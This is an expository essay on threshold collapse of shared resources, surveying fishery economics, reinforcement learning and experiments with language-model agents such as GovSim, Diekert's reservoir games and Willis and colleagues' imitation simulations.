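# Threshold collapse of shared resources among learning agents

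## Shared resources, thresholds and learning agents

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use, that is hard to keep anyone from using, and that leaves less for others when one user takes some. Fisheries, pastures, groundwater and irrigation systems are the standard examples, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) adds access to geosynchronous orbit. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) reduces the definition to two properties, subtractability and non-excludability. A radio broadcast lacks only subtractability, because one listener leaves the signal intact for others, and a stocked pond behind a fence lacks only non-excludability, because its owner can lock the gate.

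Many shared resources wear down gradually and recover once people use them less. Others fail abruptly. A lake can take in fertiliser for decades with little visible change and then fill with algae, and a fish stock can shrink a little every year until one year it doesn't recover. Threshold collapse happens when use slightly above a limit causes a large loss that users cannot undo. Economists, ecologists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have studied how people and artificial agents behave near such limits when each gains from what it takes. They disagree about what causes overshoot, which is total use beyond the limit. Some blame each user's incentive to take more. Others point to a fear of collapse that is too weak or too vague to restrain users, or to the difficulty of learning where the limit is before crossing it.

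### How a stock grows, and how it stops growing

The stock is the amount of the resource present at a given time. The sustainable yield is the amount that users can take in a period without leaving the next period's stock smaller. It depends on the stock, because fish come from fish, and the usual description of that dependence is the logistic equation. Write S for the stock, r for its growth rate when numbers are low, K for the carrying capacity (the largest stock the environment supports) and H for the harvest:

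dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − H

A fish stock grows slowly when it is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is nearly full, because food and space run short. Growth peaks at half the carrying capacity, K. With K at 100 tons and an intrinsic growth rate, r, of 0.4 a year, a stock of 50 tons grows by 10 tons a year, while a stock of 20 or 80 tons grows by 6.4. Fisheries economics has used the half-capacity point as a reference since the 1950s, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies it to groups of language-model agents.

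Suppose a fleet takes 6.4 tons every year. At 80 tons, the stock recovers from a bad year because a slightly smaller stock grows faster than the fleet fishes. At 20 tons, a bad year leaves a smaller stock that grows more slowly, and because the fleet's catch stays the same, the fish eventually run out. A fixed quota can therefore create a collapse threshold even where the biology has none. The stock can still recover from below this threshold if the fleet stops fishing in time, for example when 15 tons are left.

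Some populations lack that ability. Where animals must find mates or shoal for protection, sparse numbers breed worse per head, a pattern that ecologists call an Allee effect. Li and colleagues write its strong form by adding one factor to the equation, with A for the critical stock:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K)(S/A − 1) − H

The new factor is positive above A, where an unfished stock grows, and negative below A, where the stock shrinks even without fishing. If A is 20 tons in the example, a stock of 15 tons gains 5.1 tons a year under the plain logistic model but loses about 1.3 under the model with a critical level. Only the signs of these figures can be compared fairly, because the extra factor also inflates growth at high stocks. The critical level raises the most productive stock from 50 tons to about 71, so a manager who trusts the simpler curve aims for a stock that is too low and too close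 to A. Weather adds to the risk because, as Li and colleagues point out, random fluctuations can push even a stock at a stable level above A down past it.

A threshold is a level of stock or use beyond which the resource collapses or its growth drops sharply. Many authors call this a "tipping point", but Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, note that mathematicians distinguish the two terms. In mathematics, a threshold is the boundary between two conditions that a system can settle into, and a tipping point is the critical value of a driver, such as temperature, at which the system's long-run behaviour changes in kind. Not every definition requires the change to be sudden or permanent. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, start from a small change in conditions that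 has a large effect, and treat abruptness and irreversibility as features that definitions often add.

A regime shift is a lasting change in how the resource grows, caused by crossing a threshold. Users can sometimes reverse one, but with difficulty. Rocha and colleagues cite observational work in which forest gives way to savanna at about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, while savanna turns back into forest only at about 2,000. Ecologists call the gap between these two thresholds hysteresis. In the extreme case, the system enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Extinction is the clearest example, because a stock of zero grows by zero under either equation.

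### The arithmetic of one small lake

Much of the recent work on artificial agents uses the same fishery. It comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to study how groups of language models manage a shared resource. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Once a month five users choose their catches, all at the same time. Whatever remains doubles by the end of the month, up to the cap of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons the lake collapses and yields nothing more, and a run lasts 12 months at most. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) puts the growth rule in a single line, which with the capacity held at 100 reads:

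next stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

Because the remainder doubles, the sustainable yield is half the stock in the lake. For a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons per user. Piatti and colleagues call this yield the "sustainability threshold". The term can be confusing, because exceeding it slightly in a single month shrinks the stock without destroying it.

| Monthly catch | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Total over 12 months |
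|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| All five take 11 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| All take 11 once, then 10 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 225 |
| One takes 11, four take 10 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38 | 293 |

*Tons in the lake at the start of each month, and the group's total catch.*

At 10 tons each, the group takes 50 tons a month, the other 50 double back to 100, and the year's catch is 600 tons. (A group that knew when the run would end could empty the lake in month 12 and reach 650, but the agents' rules include no end date.) At 11 tons each, the stock at the start of each month is 100, 90, 70 and then 30 tons. In month four the users try to take 55 tons but get only the 30 that are left. Their total catch is 195 tons, about a third of what they would have caught at 10 tons each.

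The collapse is fast because any shortfall below 100 tons doubles each month that the group takes 50 tons. One month at 11 tons each leaves the lake 10 tons short. Returning to 10 tons each does not stop the decline, because 50 tons is more than half of the remaining 90. The shortfall grows to 20, 40 and then 80 tons, and the fish are gone in month five. Taking 8 tons each in the second month would have restored the stock, with the group giving up 10 tons of catch to make up for the 5 extra tons it took. Even a single user who takes 11 tons each month while the other four keep to 10 empties the lake by month six.

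The 5-ton limit has little effect on these results. It matters only when a group leaves a few tons behind, and in every declining row of the table the last catch takes everything. Although GovSim has a threshold, rapid ordinary depletion is usually what empties the lake. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery under the same rules and added a mirror image of it in which housemates must clear away accumulating trash.

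### Three kinds of collapse

Studies often use "collapse" for events that put quite different demands on the users, so a result about one may not hold for another.

GovSim is a case of gradual depletion under rules that the users know. The agents' instructions include the lake's capacity, the monthly doubling and a worked example that starts from 90 tons, and leave out only the 5-ton limit. The agents therefore have almost nothing to discover about how the fish grow. If a group fails, an agent has miscalculated or preferred the extra catch, or the five could not agree on shares. The more they overfish, the less warning they get. Everyone can see the stock, and at 11 tons each it shrinks for three months before the fish run out. A group that takes far more can empty the lake in the first month, as the smaller models that Piatti and colleagues tested often did. The game tests whether agents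 can work out how much they can safely catch and keep to that limit together.

Perolat and colleagues built a game in which agents move about a map collecting apples, which regrow faster where more apples remain nearby. If agents strip a local area bare, nothing grows there again until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode, so local extinction at zero stock is an absorbing state within an episode. The agents are not told this rule, and each sees only a small window of the map. They have to learn from experience, which they can do because they encounter bare patches repeatedly over many hundreds of episodes. The game therefore tests whether trial and error leads to restraint when learners can start over after a collapse, as a fishing village cannot.

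The remaining case is a hidden point at which growth changes. Schill and Rocha (2020) studied this in a field experiment, a fishing game in which it was ambiguous whether there was a climate-induced threshold below which the fishing ground would become far less productive. A small change to the GovSim lake shows why such a threshold is hard to detect. Suppose the fish double only if at least 40 tons remain after the catch, and otherwise grow by a tenth. Users who take 10 tons each never notice the change. Users who take 11 each see 100 tons and then 90, as in the original lake. Their next catch leaves 35 tons, and a month later the lake holds 38.5 tons instead of the 70 it would have held under the old rule. They take that too, for a total catch of 148.5 tons.

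Careful record-keeping would not have saved the users, since the first two months look the same in both lakes. Their choices depend on what they believe about something none of them has observed, and on how much they will risk on those beliefs. The damage is also harder to repair in the altered lake. The original lake recovers fully from 70 tons after one month at a catch of 4 tons each, while in the altered lake, at 38.5 tons, the users must first go two months without any catch.

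Some experiments mix these features. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give language-model agents a stock with logistic growth but no payoff table, so the agents must infer the effects of their fishing effort from outcomes. They count a run as collapsed when the first agent starves, even if fish remain, so their survival times measure something different from GovSim's. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* imposes an external change on the lake. In one version, capacity shrinks to 56 tons, which cuts the sustainable yield to 28 tons when the five agents need a total of 35. Overuse did not cause this shortage, and restraint in fishing cannot save all five agents.

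### Learning from reward

A learning agent changes its behaviour in response to the results of earlier actions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such agents out of trial, error and a numerical score. At each step the agent observes a state (90 tons in the lake, say), picks an action (a catch), receives a reward (the tons it lands) and moves to a new state. Its aim is the largest discounted sum of rewards,

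G = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at time t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on the next period's reward relative to this period's.

If the fish in a lake double each month, a ton left in the water becomes two tons next month, which are worth 2γ tons today, where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.9 and all five users behave alike, taking 10 tons each a month forever is worth 100 tons to each user, while taking 11 tons each a month until the lake is empty is worth about 34. At γ = 0.5, both plans are worth exactly 20 tons, and so is stripping the lake in the first month. Below 0.5, even five users in perfect agreement would do best to fish the lake out at once, so depletion alone does not prove conflict or error. Li and colleagues describe the same logic for a sole owner whose money grows faster elsewhere than the fish do in the water.

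Perolat and colleagues' agents use Q-learning. The method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step it corrects that estimate. In the form that Barfuss (2024) gives in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, leaving out an optional scaling constant, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

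The new state is s′, and the maximum is over all actions b available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate.

If such a learner starts on the full lake with every estimate at zero and α at 0.1, a catch of 10 tons raises the estimate for that action to 1.0, and a catch of 11 raises its estimate to 1.1. The agent therefore first learns that 11 is better. The harm from catching 11 appears months later, in the poor prospects of a lake with 30 tons, and basic Q-learning carries that information backwards one step at a time, from 30 tons to 70, then to 90, then to 100. The agent has to run the lake down repeatedly before the full-lake estimate reflects the danger. *Learning dynamics* (Barfuss,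 2024) lists rare events among the things that are particularly difficult to learn from experience alone. A collapse into an absorbing state is even harder to learn from, because no further experience follows unless somebody restarts the environment.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another is better. Learning agents therefore explore, which means they sometimes try actions that do not currently look best. Perolat and colleagues have their agents pick a random action with a small probability ε and the one with the highest estimate otherwise. Barfuss uses a smoother rule that makes actions with higher estimates more likely, with a parameter that controls how much more. A bad experiment on a shared lake harms everyone who uses it, not only the agent that tried it.

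The standard framework for several learners is the stochastic game, or Markov game. It consists of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agents' joint action. In the fishery, the state is the stock, the joint action is the five catches together, the doubling rule determines the transitions, and each user's reward is their catch.

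The game is hard for a learner because the other learners are part of its environment and keep changing. If a learner takes 10 tons from a full lake, the lake will hold 100 tons next month as long as the other four also take 10 each. Once they take 11 each, the same action leaves the lake with 92 tons next month. The learner's old estimate is then wrong, even though the lake itself works as before. Perolat and colleagues accept this problem and give each agent a method designed for a single learner. Barfuss makes the mathematics tractable partly by excluding absorbing states, so recovery always remains possible in his game, which has one prosperous state and one degraded state.

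### Adapting without retraining

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It stores what it learns in numerical weights, which normally stay fixed after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes in-weights learning, which happens during training, from in-context learning, where the model works out the answer from examples in the text it is given. It also describes in-context reinforcement learning, in which an outside program keeps feeding the model a growing record of its own states, actions and rewards, so that the model's choices improve without any change to its weights.

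In most resource experiments, language-model agents adapt only through the text in their prompts. Each month, GovSim prompts the model with the rules of the fishery and a dated list of memories, which can include past catches and a limit the group has agreed on, and the model replies with the number of tons to catch. The model itself does not change between months. Piatti and colleagues describe the simulation as a Markov game in which the catch is the reward, but no learning rule uses that reward. The prompt states that each ton earns a thousand dollars and that the agent's goal is a good income over many months. The experimenter sets no discount factor, so how heavily later months count depends on the model's training and on the wording of that goal.

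A model may also have learned the right answer in training. When the link between action and reward is explicit, it may cooperate because it remembers that answer from its training text, without having worked it out. Gupta and colleagues hide the payoffs partly for this reason. Their agents, too, adapt by reading about their own results and those of their peers.

Researchers can retrain a language model on the outcomes of its actions. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updates to the context with updates to the weights, and its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can refine how agents use the experience they have kept. Without retraining, a language-model agent carries very little from a collapse into its next run. A GovSim agent that empties the lake restarts with the same weights and a single memory that the lake holds 100 tons of fish, whereas a Q-learner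 that strips its patch of apples starts the next episode with changed estimates.

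## The case that self-interested users will overshoot

The oldest explanation of overshoot is that users keep everything they take from a shared resource but bear only part of the damage. Each can therefore gain by taking more, even when everyone doing so leaves them all worse off, so overshoot does not require anyone to make a mistake.

### More boats for the same fish

Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) gave the argument its classic economic form. A few years earlier, Gordon had surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, Canada. The island's catch had not risen for years, although the numbers of fishermen and traps had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, 2024).

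The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, uses a short derivation to explain why boats keep joining a fishery. Suppose the total catch is worth 100 however many boats go out, the boats share it equally, and each boat costs 5 to rent. One boat makes a profit of 95. With two boats, each still makes 45, so a second joins, and others follow until there are 20 boats and nobody makes a profit. Newcomers look at the average catch per boat and ignore that their own catch comes out of everyone else's.

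Economists call the lost surplus rent, and by overexploitation Gordon meant this waste, which can happen without a collapse. Boats stop arriving when fish are so scarce that fishing only just covers its costs. In his equations this happens at a stock of q/c, where q is the cost of a unit of fishing effort and c measures how easily effort turns into catch. If q/c is above the critical level below which the population shrinks even without fishing, the fishery is wasteful but safe. Cheaper fuel lowers q and better gear raises c, and either can move q/c below the critical level.

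Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all of its value, "nearly +1", while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own part is "only a fraction of −1". He therefore keeps adding animals, as does everyone else. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", but this follows only if the herdsman's gain exceeds his share of the damage at every herd size, including the last one before the grass fails. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay conceptually flawed because it blames free will in a limited world, when Gordon and others had already analysed the problem as one of property rights. Property rights affect the prediction because open access lets newcomers in until the surplus is gone, whereas five users with exclusive rights to a lake can each expect a share of its future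 yield.

### The private and the group cost of one more unit

Hardin's comparison can be adapted to a resource with a threshold. Suppose an extra unit is worth b to the user who takes it and raises the chance of collapse by Δp. Let V be the value of that user's own share of the resource's future, which a collapse would destroy. The expected private cost of the unit is then Δp·V, and a user who cares only about their own gain takes it if

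b > Δp·V

A collapse costs all N users their future shares. The group as a whole therefore loses from the extra unit if

b < N·Δp·V

When b lies between Δp·V and N·Δp·V, overuse benefits the individual and harms the group. Suppose five users would each lose V = 100 in a collapse, and an extra unit is worth 3 but adds one percentage point to the risk of collapse. Each extra unit adds an expected loss of 1 for every user, or 5 for the group. A user who takes one comes out 2 ahead, and the other four lose 1 each. If all five take one, each gains 3 and loses 5. Each user is still better off taking the unit, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all chosen otherwise.

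The conclusion changes if the extra unit adds ten points to the risk. The user's own expected loss is then 10, which exceeds the gain of 3, so a purely selfish user holds back. With these numbers, the user's choice switches at three points of added risk. Anyone who thinks fear of collapse can restrain users will want to argue that an extra unit adds this much risk at real thresholds.

Defenders of the incentive view can reply that V is not fixed. If the whole future of the resource is worth 500, five users have 100 each to lose, but fifty have only 10 each. A ten-point risk then gives each of the fifty an expected loss of only 1, so taking the unit is worthwhile again, although the total expected loss is still 50. V also depends on what a user expects the others to do. One of the original five who expects the others to strip the resource soon might value their own future share at 20 instead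 of 100. The expected loss from the ten-point risk is then 2, which is less than the gain of 3 from taking the unit, so expecting others to overuse the resource gives the user a reason to overuse it too.

### Fishery games over time

To work out V, a user has to predict what the other users will do, and they are making the same calculation. The standard model is the "Great Fish War", which Levhari and Mirman published in 1980. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) solves it step by step. Two identical users fish one stock, and the stock they leave behind grows. The benefit of a catch is its logarithm, so each extra ton is worth less than the one before and a catch of zero is infinitely bad. Neither user affects the price the other gets for fish.

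In the simplest version, the fish left in the water multiply by a constant factor each period. At equilibrium, where neither of the two users can gain by changing strategy alone, each takes a share (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) of the stock, where γ is the discount factor. The best joint plan is for each to take (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, each user takes 9.1% at equilibrium instead of 5%. Each user takes too much because the other will catch part of whatever is left. *Harvesting the Commons* makes the general point that each user acts as though they discounted the future more heavily than the group would.

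Overuse on this scale may not wipe out the fish. The stock changes by a factor of aγ/(2 − γ) each period under rivalry and aγ under cooperation. If the fish double each period, as in the GovSim lake, cooperating users run the stock down towards zero only when γ is below one-half, but rivals do so whenever it is below two-thirds. Between those values, the stock grows under cooperation and shrinks under rivalry. Above two-thirds, it grows even when two selfish users have no agreement. For N users, the threshold under rivalry is N/(N + 1), which is 0.83 for five users and 0.98 for fifty, so larger groups need more patience to avoid depletion.

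In the main version of Levhari and Mirman's model, growth slows as the stock fills, and the fish never die out. With a growth exponent of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, two rivals hold the stock at 29% of its unfished level, though both would do better at 45%. They take 71% of the fish each period instead of 55% and land about a sixth less in the long run. The stock's survival owes much to the assumption that very small stocks multiply very fast, whereas populations with a critical level shrink once they fall below it.

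Other models further weaken the case that self-interested users will overshoot. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised all the equilibria of games of this kind in which users respond only to the current stock. They found an example in which users fish too little, and proved only that users always get lower payoffs than they could have had. Akao and Sorger (2012) describe a case, from a model by Dockner and Nishimura, in which rivals keep a positive stock even though the best joint plan would exhaust it.

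How much users overfish also depends on what they can react to. Amir and Nannerup show that two selfish users who had to commit at the start to a full schedule of catches would choose the jointly best path, because neither could respond to fish left in the water by taking more. Users who adjust their catches as the stock changes do worst. Users who also remember past catches can threaten to return to heavy fishing if the other cheats. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, found that such threats can make both users better off, though repeated or severe defections limit what the threats achieve.

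These models can be used to test whether incentives explain a given collapse. *Draining the Energy Commons* applied this test to groups of four language-model agents that drew on a shared energy reserve and were instructed to protect their own supply. They could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. At a discount factor of 0.95, the calculated self-interested solution preserved the reserve, but the agents drained it. When their demand was a fifth above the reserve's maximum renewal rate, their early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The agents behaved like optimisers who care much less about the future, so the conflict of interest alone does not explain the damage. Overshoot by selfish agents is weak evidence for the incentive view unless overshooting would have served their interests.

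### Adding a risk of collapse

The Great Fish War model has no threshold. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk* (Walker, Weikard and Richter, 2015) adds a risk of permanent collapse that rises as fewer fish remain. In its main case, the chance of collapse each period is 2% when the remaining stock is half of carrying capacity and 10% when it is a tenth, and collapse is certain at 1% or less.

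The risk of collapse can make users careful when fish stocks grow quickly, but when stocks grow slowly and users discount the future heavily, the best response is to catch everything before a collapse destroys it. Walker and colleagues call this "pre-emptive depletion", and it happens under a wider range of conditions when one user is free-riding than when all cooperate.

They then asked whether an agreement among all users would survive if any one of them could leave. If only long-run payoffs count, some agreements hold for any number of users, because leaving would eventually empty the sea and reduce the payoff to zero. But a defector also catches fish while the stock is running down. When Walker and colleagues counted that catch, full agreement held for two users at most, and only if they were patient enough and the stock grew slowly enough. This is a better argument for the incentive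 view than Hardin's pasture, because all the users know that collapse is possible and permanent, yet the chance to profit as the stock declines still breaks the agreement.

### An uncertain tipping point

Maas, Goemans and colleagues (2017), in *Dilemmas, coordination and defection*, studied users who know that a tipping point exists but not where it is. In their model, this uncertainty creates both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, in which each user's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Both of the model's equilibria involve overuse, and one makes destruction of the resource certain.

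A small game with illustrative numbers has the same structure. Five users each choose how much to catch. The limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 120 tons. If the total catch exceeds it, the resource collapses and nobody gets anything.

| Catch per user | Total catch | Chance of survival | Expected catch per user | Best catch for one user if the others stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
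| 12 | 60 | 75% | 9 | 36 |
| 20 | 100 | 25% | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 150 | 0% | 0 | Nothing helps |

*Catches in tons.*

The group does best when each user takes 12 tons. But a single user who switches to 36 tons raises their own expected catch from 9 to 16.2 tons, even though the resource then probably collapses. Users have an incentive to take more until everyone takes 20 tons, an equilibrium in which the resource has a 25% chance of survival. Everyone taking 30 tons is also an equilibrium, because the other four users together take 120 tons, the highest possible limit, and no single user can save the resource by taking less. A group can end up there simply because its members expect to.

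In a laboratory experiment with single-period games, Maas and colleagues found that uncertainty reduced coordination and made destruction of the resource more likely. Taxes and fines lowered use and prevented destruction. Single-period games leave out the pressures that Cave studied, because players can't later reward or punish each other's choices.

### Copying whoever earns more

Overuse can also spread among users who calculate nothing and copy those who do better. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with three small language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models wrote 9,216 strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a Selfish one.

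The strategies played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares the proceeds. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common-pool resource game, each user takes either a single or a double share of a stock. If all take single shares, they harvest half of a full stock and it grows back completely. If all take double shares, the stock falls to zero and stays there.

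Group size sharply changes the incentive to overharvest in the resource game. In a group of four with a full stock, one user who takes a double share leaves next round's stock 16% below capacity. In a group of 64, the same act doubles the user's catch and leaves the stock only 0.8% lower.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 people who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. After playing four games, each person compared earnings with another person chosen at random and was more likely to copy that person's choice if it had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

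| Game | Group size | Collective users at the end | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common-pool resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |

*Results from Willis and colleagues. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible group total to 100% for the highest.*

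In groups of 64, Selfish strategies took over in every game, and those from Claude and GPT made up two-thirds of the population in the resource game. Selfishness was not the only problem, because even groups made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare at that size. Groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies did well. In the resource game alone, all three models responded to the word "collective" itself with strategies closer to their Selfish ones.

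The results for small groups are harder to reconcile with Hardin's argument. Gemini's strategies made up 84% of the population in those groups, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, and groups of four did well with any mixture of the two. Selfish instructions evidently did not stop these strategies from conserving the stock when each user would bear a quarter of the loss.

### How much depends on the set-up

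Willis and colleagues tested the imitation rule most thoroughly. In the main runs, imitation was weak. Even a user with the lowest possible earnings who met one with the highest copied them only 73% of the time. They repeated the runs with that figure at 56% and at 98%. Stronger imitation cut welfare in the resource game from 24% to 8% in groups of 64, but raised it from 83% to 94% in groups of four. In the groups of four, the share of Collective users fell from 61% to 12% over the same range, as Gemini's Selfish strategies took over without ruining the resource. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four hardly changed the results.

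In all these runs, people compared their own earnings with those of a random member of the whole population. They did not copy successful groups or care about anything except their own payoff. Every game also began with a full stock, so a strategy that had just destroyed one resource was then used on a new one. A lasting collapse would not necessarily favour restraint, though, because it would hurt everyone sharing the resource equally, and this kind of imitation responds only to differences in earnings.

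Willis and colleagues kept users anonymous and unable to communicate throughout. Each strategy received the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities. It could punish greedy users only by taking more itself, which also hurt the restrained ones. The poor results in groups of 64 are therefore evidence about large, anonymous groups without communication, and do not establish how the same strategies would perform if users had names, reputations or a way to agree on limits.

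Some real systems look like this. Willis and colleagues have in mind AI assistants that share an online service with a usage limit, each working for a different person and unable to negotiate with the others. They also cite programs that collect training data for language models, which competed so aggressively for material from small code-hosting websites that they knocked some of the sites offline.

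## The case that fear of collapse makes restraint self-interested

Selfish users overuse a resource when the gain from taking more exceeds their own expected loss from a collapse. Close to a threshold, this comparison can favour restraint even for a selfish user, because a small increase in use may destroy everything they hoped to take later. If that is right, selfishness alone doesn't explain overshoot. Users may also care little about the future, think a collapse would be mild, or expect others to cause one anyway.

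### A limit that everyone knows

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) turns this idea into a game played over many periods. In each period, N users can take up to R units in total. If they take T or less, the resource refills completely. If they exceed T even once, it never yields anything again, so collapse is an absorbing state. Diekert's example is a freshwater reservoir that saltwater ruins permanently once the water table falls too low.

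When users know T, each can keep to an equal share of it for ever or take everything the others leave. Write u for the benefit of a given amount of water and γ for the discount factor. Keeping to the limit is an equilibrium if

u(T/N) / (1 − γ) ≥ u(R − (N − 1)T/N)

The left side is the value of taking a fair share in every period, and the right side is the value of emptying the reservoir once while the others take only their shares. Suppose five farms share a reservoir of 100 units with a limit of 50, the benefit is the square root of the amount a farm takes, and γ is 0.9. Taking ten units a year forever is worth 31.6 to a farm. Taking the 60 units that the other four leave is worth only 7.7, so no farm gains by cheating. The farms need no contract or police, because a farm that cheats loses its own future water in the collapse. Diekert quotes the economist Scott Barrett on this point: "nature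 herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

Emptying the reservoir at once is also always an equilibrium, because a farm that expects the others to take everything saves no water by holding back. Each of the five farms then gets 20 units once, worth 4.5 to it, and nothing afterwards. So even when users know the limit, fear of collapse restrains them only if they expect one another to hold back.

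### Searching for the limit in the dark

Users of a real reservoir rarely know where the limit is. In Diekert's main model, they know the highest total use that has proved safe so far, s, and how likely the limit is to lie at each level above it. They can learn more only by using more. *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert 2015), an earlier version of the paper, describes this learning as "only affirmative". If an increase does no harm, the users learn that the new level is safe, but not how much closer they have come to the limit.

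Raising their use gradually doesn't help the five farms, because they get no warning as they near the limit and only get the extra water later. Suppose they have always used 20 units in total and consider every limit between 20 and 100 equally likely. If they raise their use to 48 units in one year, the reservoir has a 65% chance of surviving. If they go to 34 first and then to 48, it has an 82.5% chance of surviving the first step and, if it does, a 79% chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is still 65%.

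Users therefore benefit from searching for the limit at most once. If they want to reach a higher level, they should make the whole increase in the first period. If the resource survives, they have no reason to go further, since any increase worth the risk would have been worth including in the first step. The more they already know they can take safely, the smaller the step they will risk, because they have more to lose.

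Diekert proves that selfish users can follow this pattern without any agreement. In the "cautious equilibrium", they either stay at the known safe level for good or raise their use once and then stay. For the reservoir, Diekert's formulas put total use after the search at

100/3 + N(1 − γ)(100 − s)/(3γ)

up to a maximum of 100. If the result is lower than s, nobody searches.

| Users | Total use after the search | Chance that the reservoir survives | Known safe level at which nobody searches |
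|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 80% | 36 or more |
| 5 | 48 | 65% | 44 or more |
| 10 | 63 | 46% | 51 or more |
| 50 | 100 | 0% | 77 or more |

*Illustrative figures from Diekert's formulas, with γ = 0.9 and 20 units known to be safe at the start.*

In this example, the best plan for a group of any size is the one a sole owner would choose. Larger groups take more risk because each user keeps any extra unit they take, while everyone shares the added danger. A weaker effect reduces risk-taking, because a successful search benefits everyone but each user counts only their own benefit. Fifty farms would empty the reservoir at once in any equilibrium, unless they already knew that more than 64 units were safe. An unknown threshold can therefore restrain a small group, or a large one that already does well from its present level of use.

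Diekert's result is more hopeful than that of the single-period model of Maas and colleagues, in which both equilibria involve overuse, because Diekert's users start from a level they know to be safe and can benefit from it in later periods. But Diekert makes restraint easier by assuming that use below the threshold never reduces next year's supply, whereas in the GovSim lake any catch above the sustainable yield leaves fewer fish for the next month. If the stock does not renew itself, the threat of collapse can still limit early extraction, but it no longer leads users to the jointly best plan. A single search may also no longer be best if the damage depends strongly on how far users overshoot the threshold, because smaller steps then limit the harm.

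### When caution is the safer bet

With two equilibria, each user has to guess which one the others will choose. Diekert compares them by risk-dominance, a test of which strategy does better when a user is unsure about the others. Let G be what a user gains from caution, compared with grabbing, when all the others are cautious. Let L be what caution costs when all the others grab. Caution pays as long as the probability that the others grab is below

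p* = G / (G + L)

If p* is above one-half, the cautious equilibrium is risk-dominant. Suppose the five farms know that 50 units are safe but not where the limit is. A farm gets 31.6 from staying put and 7.7 from grabbing, so G is 23.9. Even if a cautious farm got no water in the year the others emptied the reservoir, L would be only 4.5, which puts the break-even probability at 84%. In Diekert's example, with ten users and a discount factor of 0.8, caution is still the better choice at a probability of 50% over a wide range of safe levels.

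This test treats the others as a block that either holds back or grabs. But one determined user can empty the reservoir, so the risk grows with the number of users. If each of the others has an independent 10% chance of grabbing, the chance that at least one does is 34% in a group of five and over 99% in a group of fifty. Restraint may therefore be in the interest of a farmer with four neighbours but not of one with 49, even if both trust each neighbour equally.

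### A game with a prosperous and a degraded state

The users in Diekert's model reason their way to an equilibrium. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues studied the risk of collapse in a game that can also include learning agents (*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, 2020). According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the players represent cities, states or unions of states, and cooperation represents policies such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

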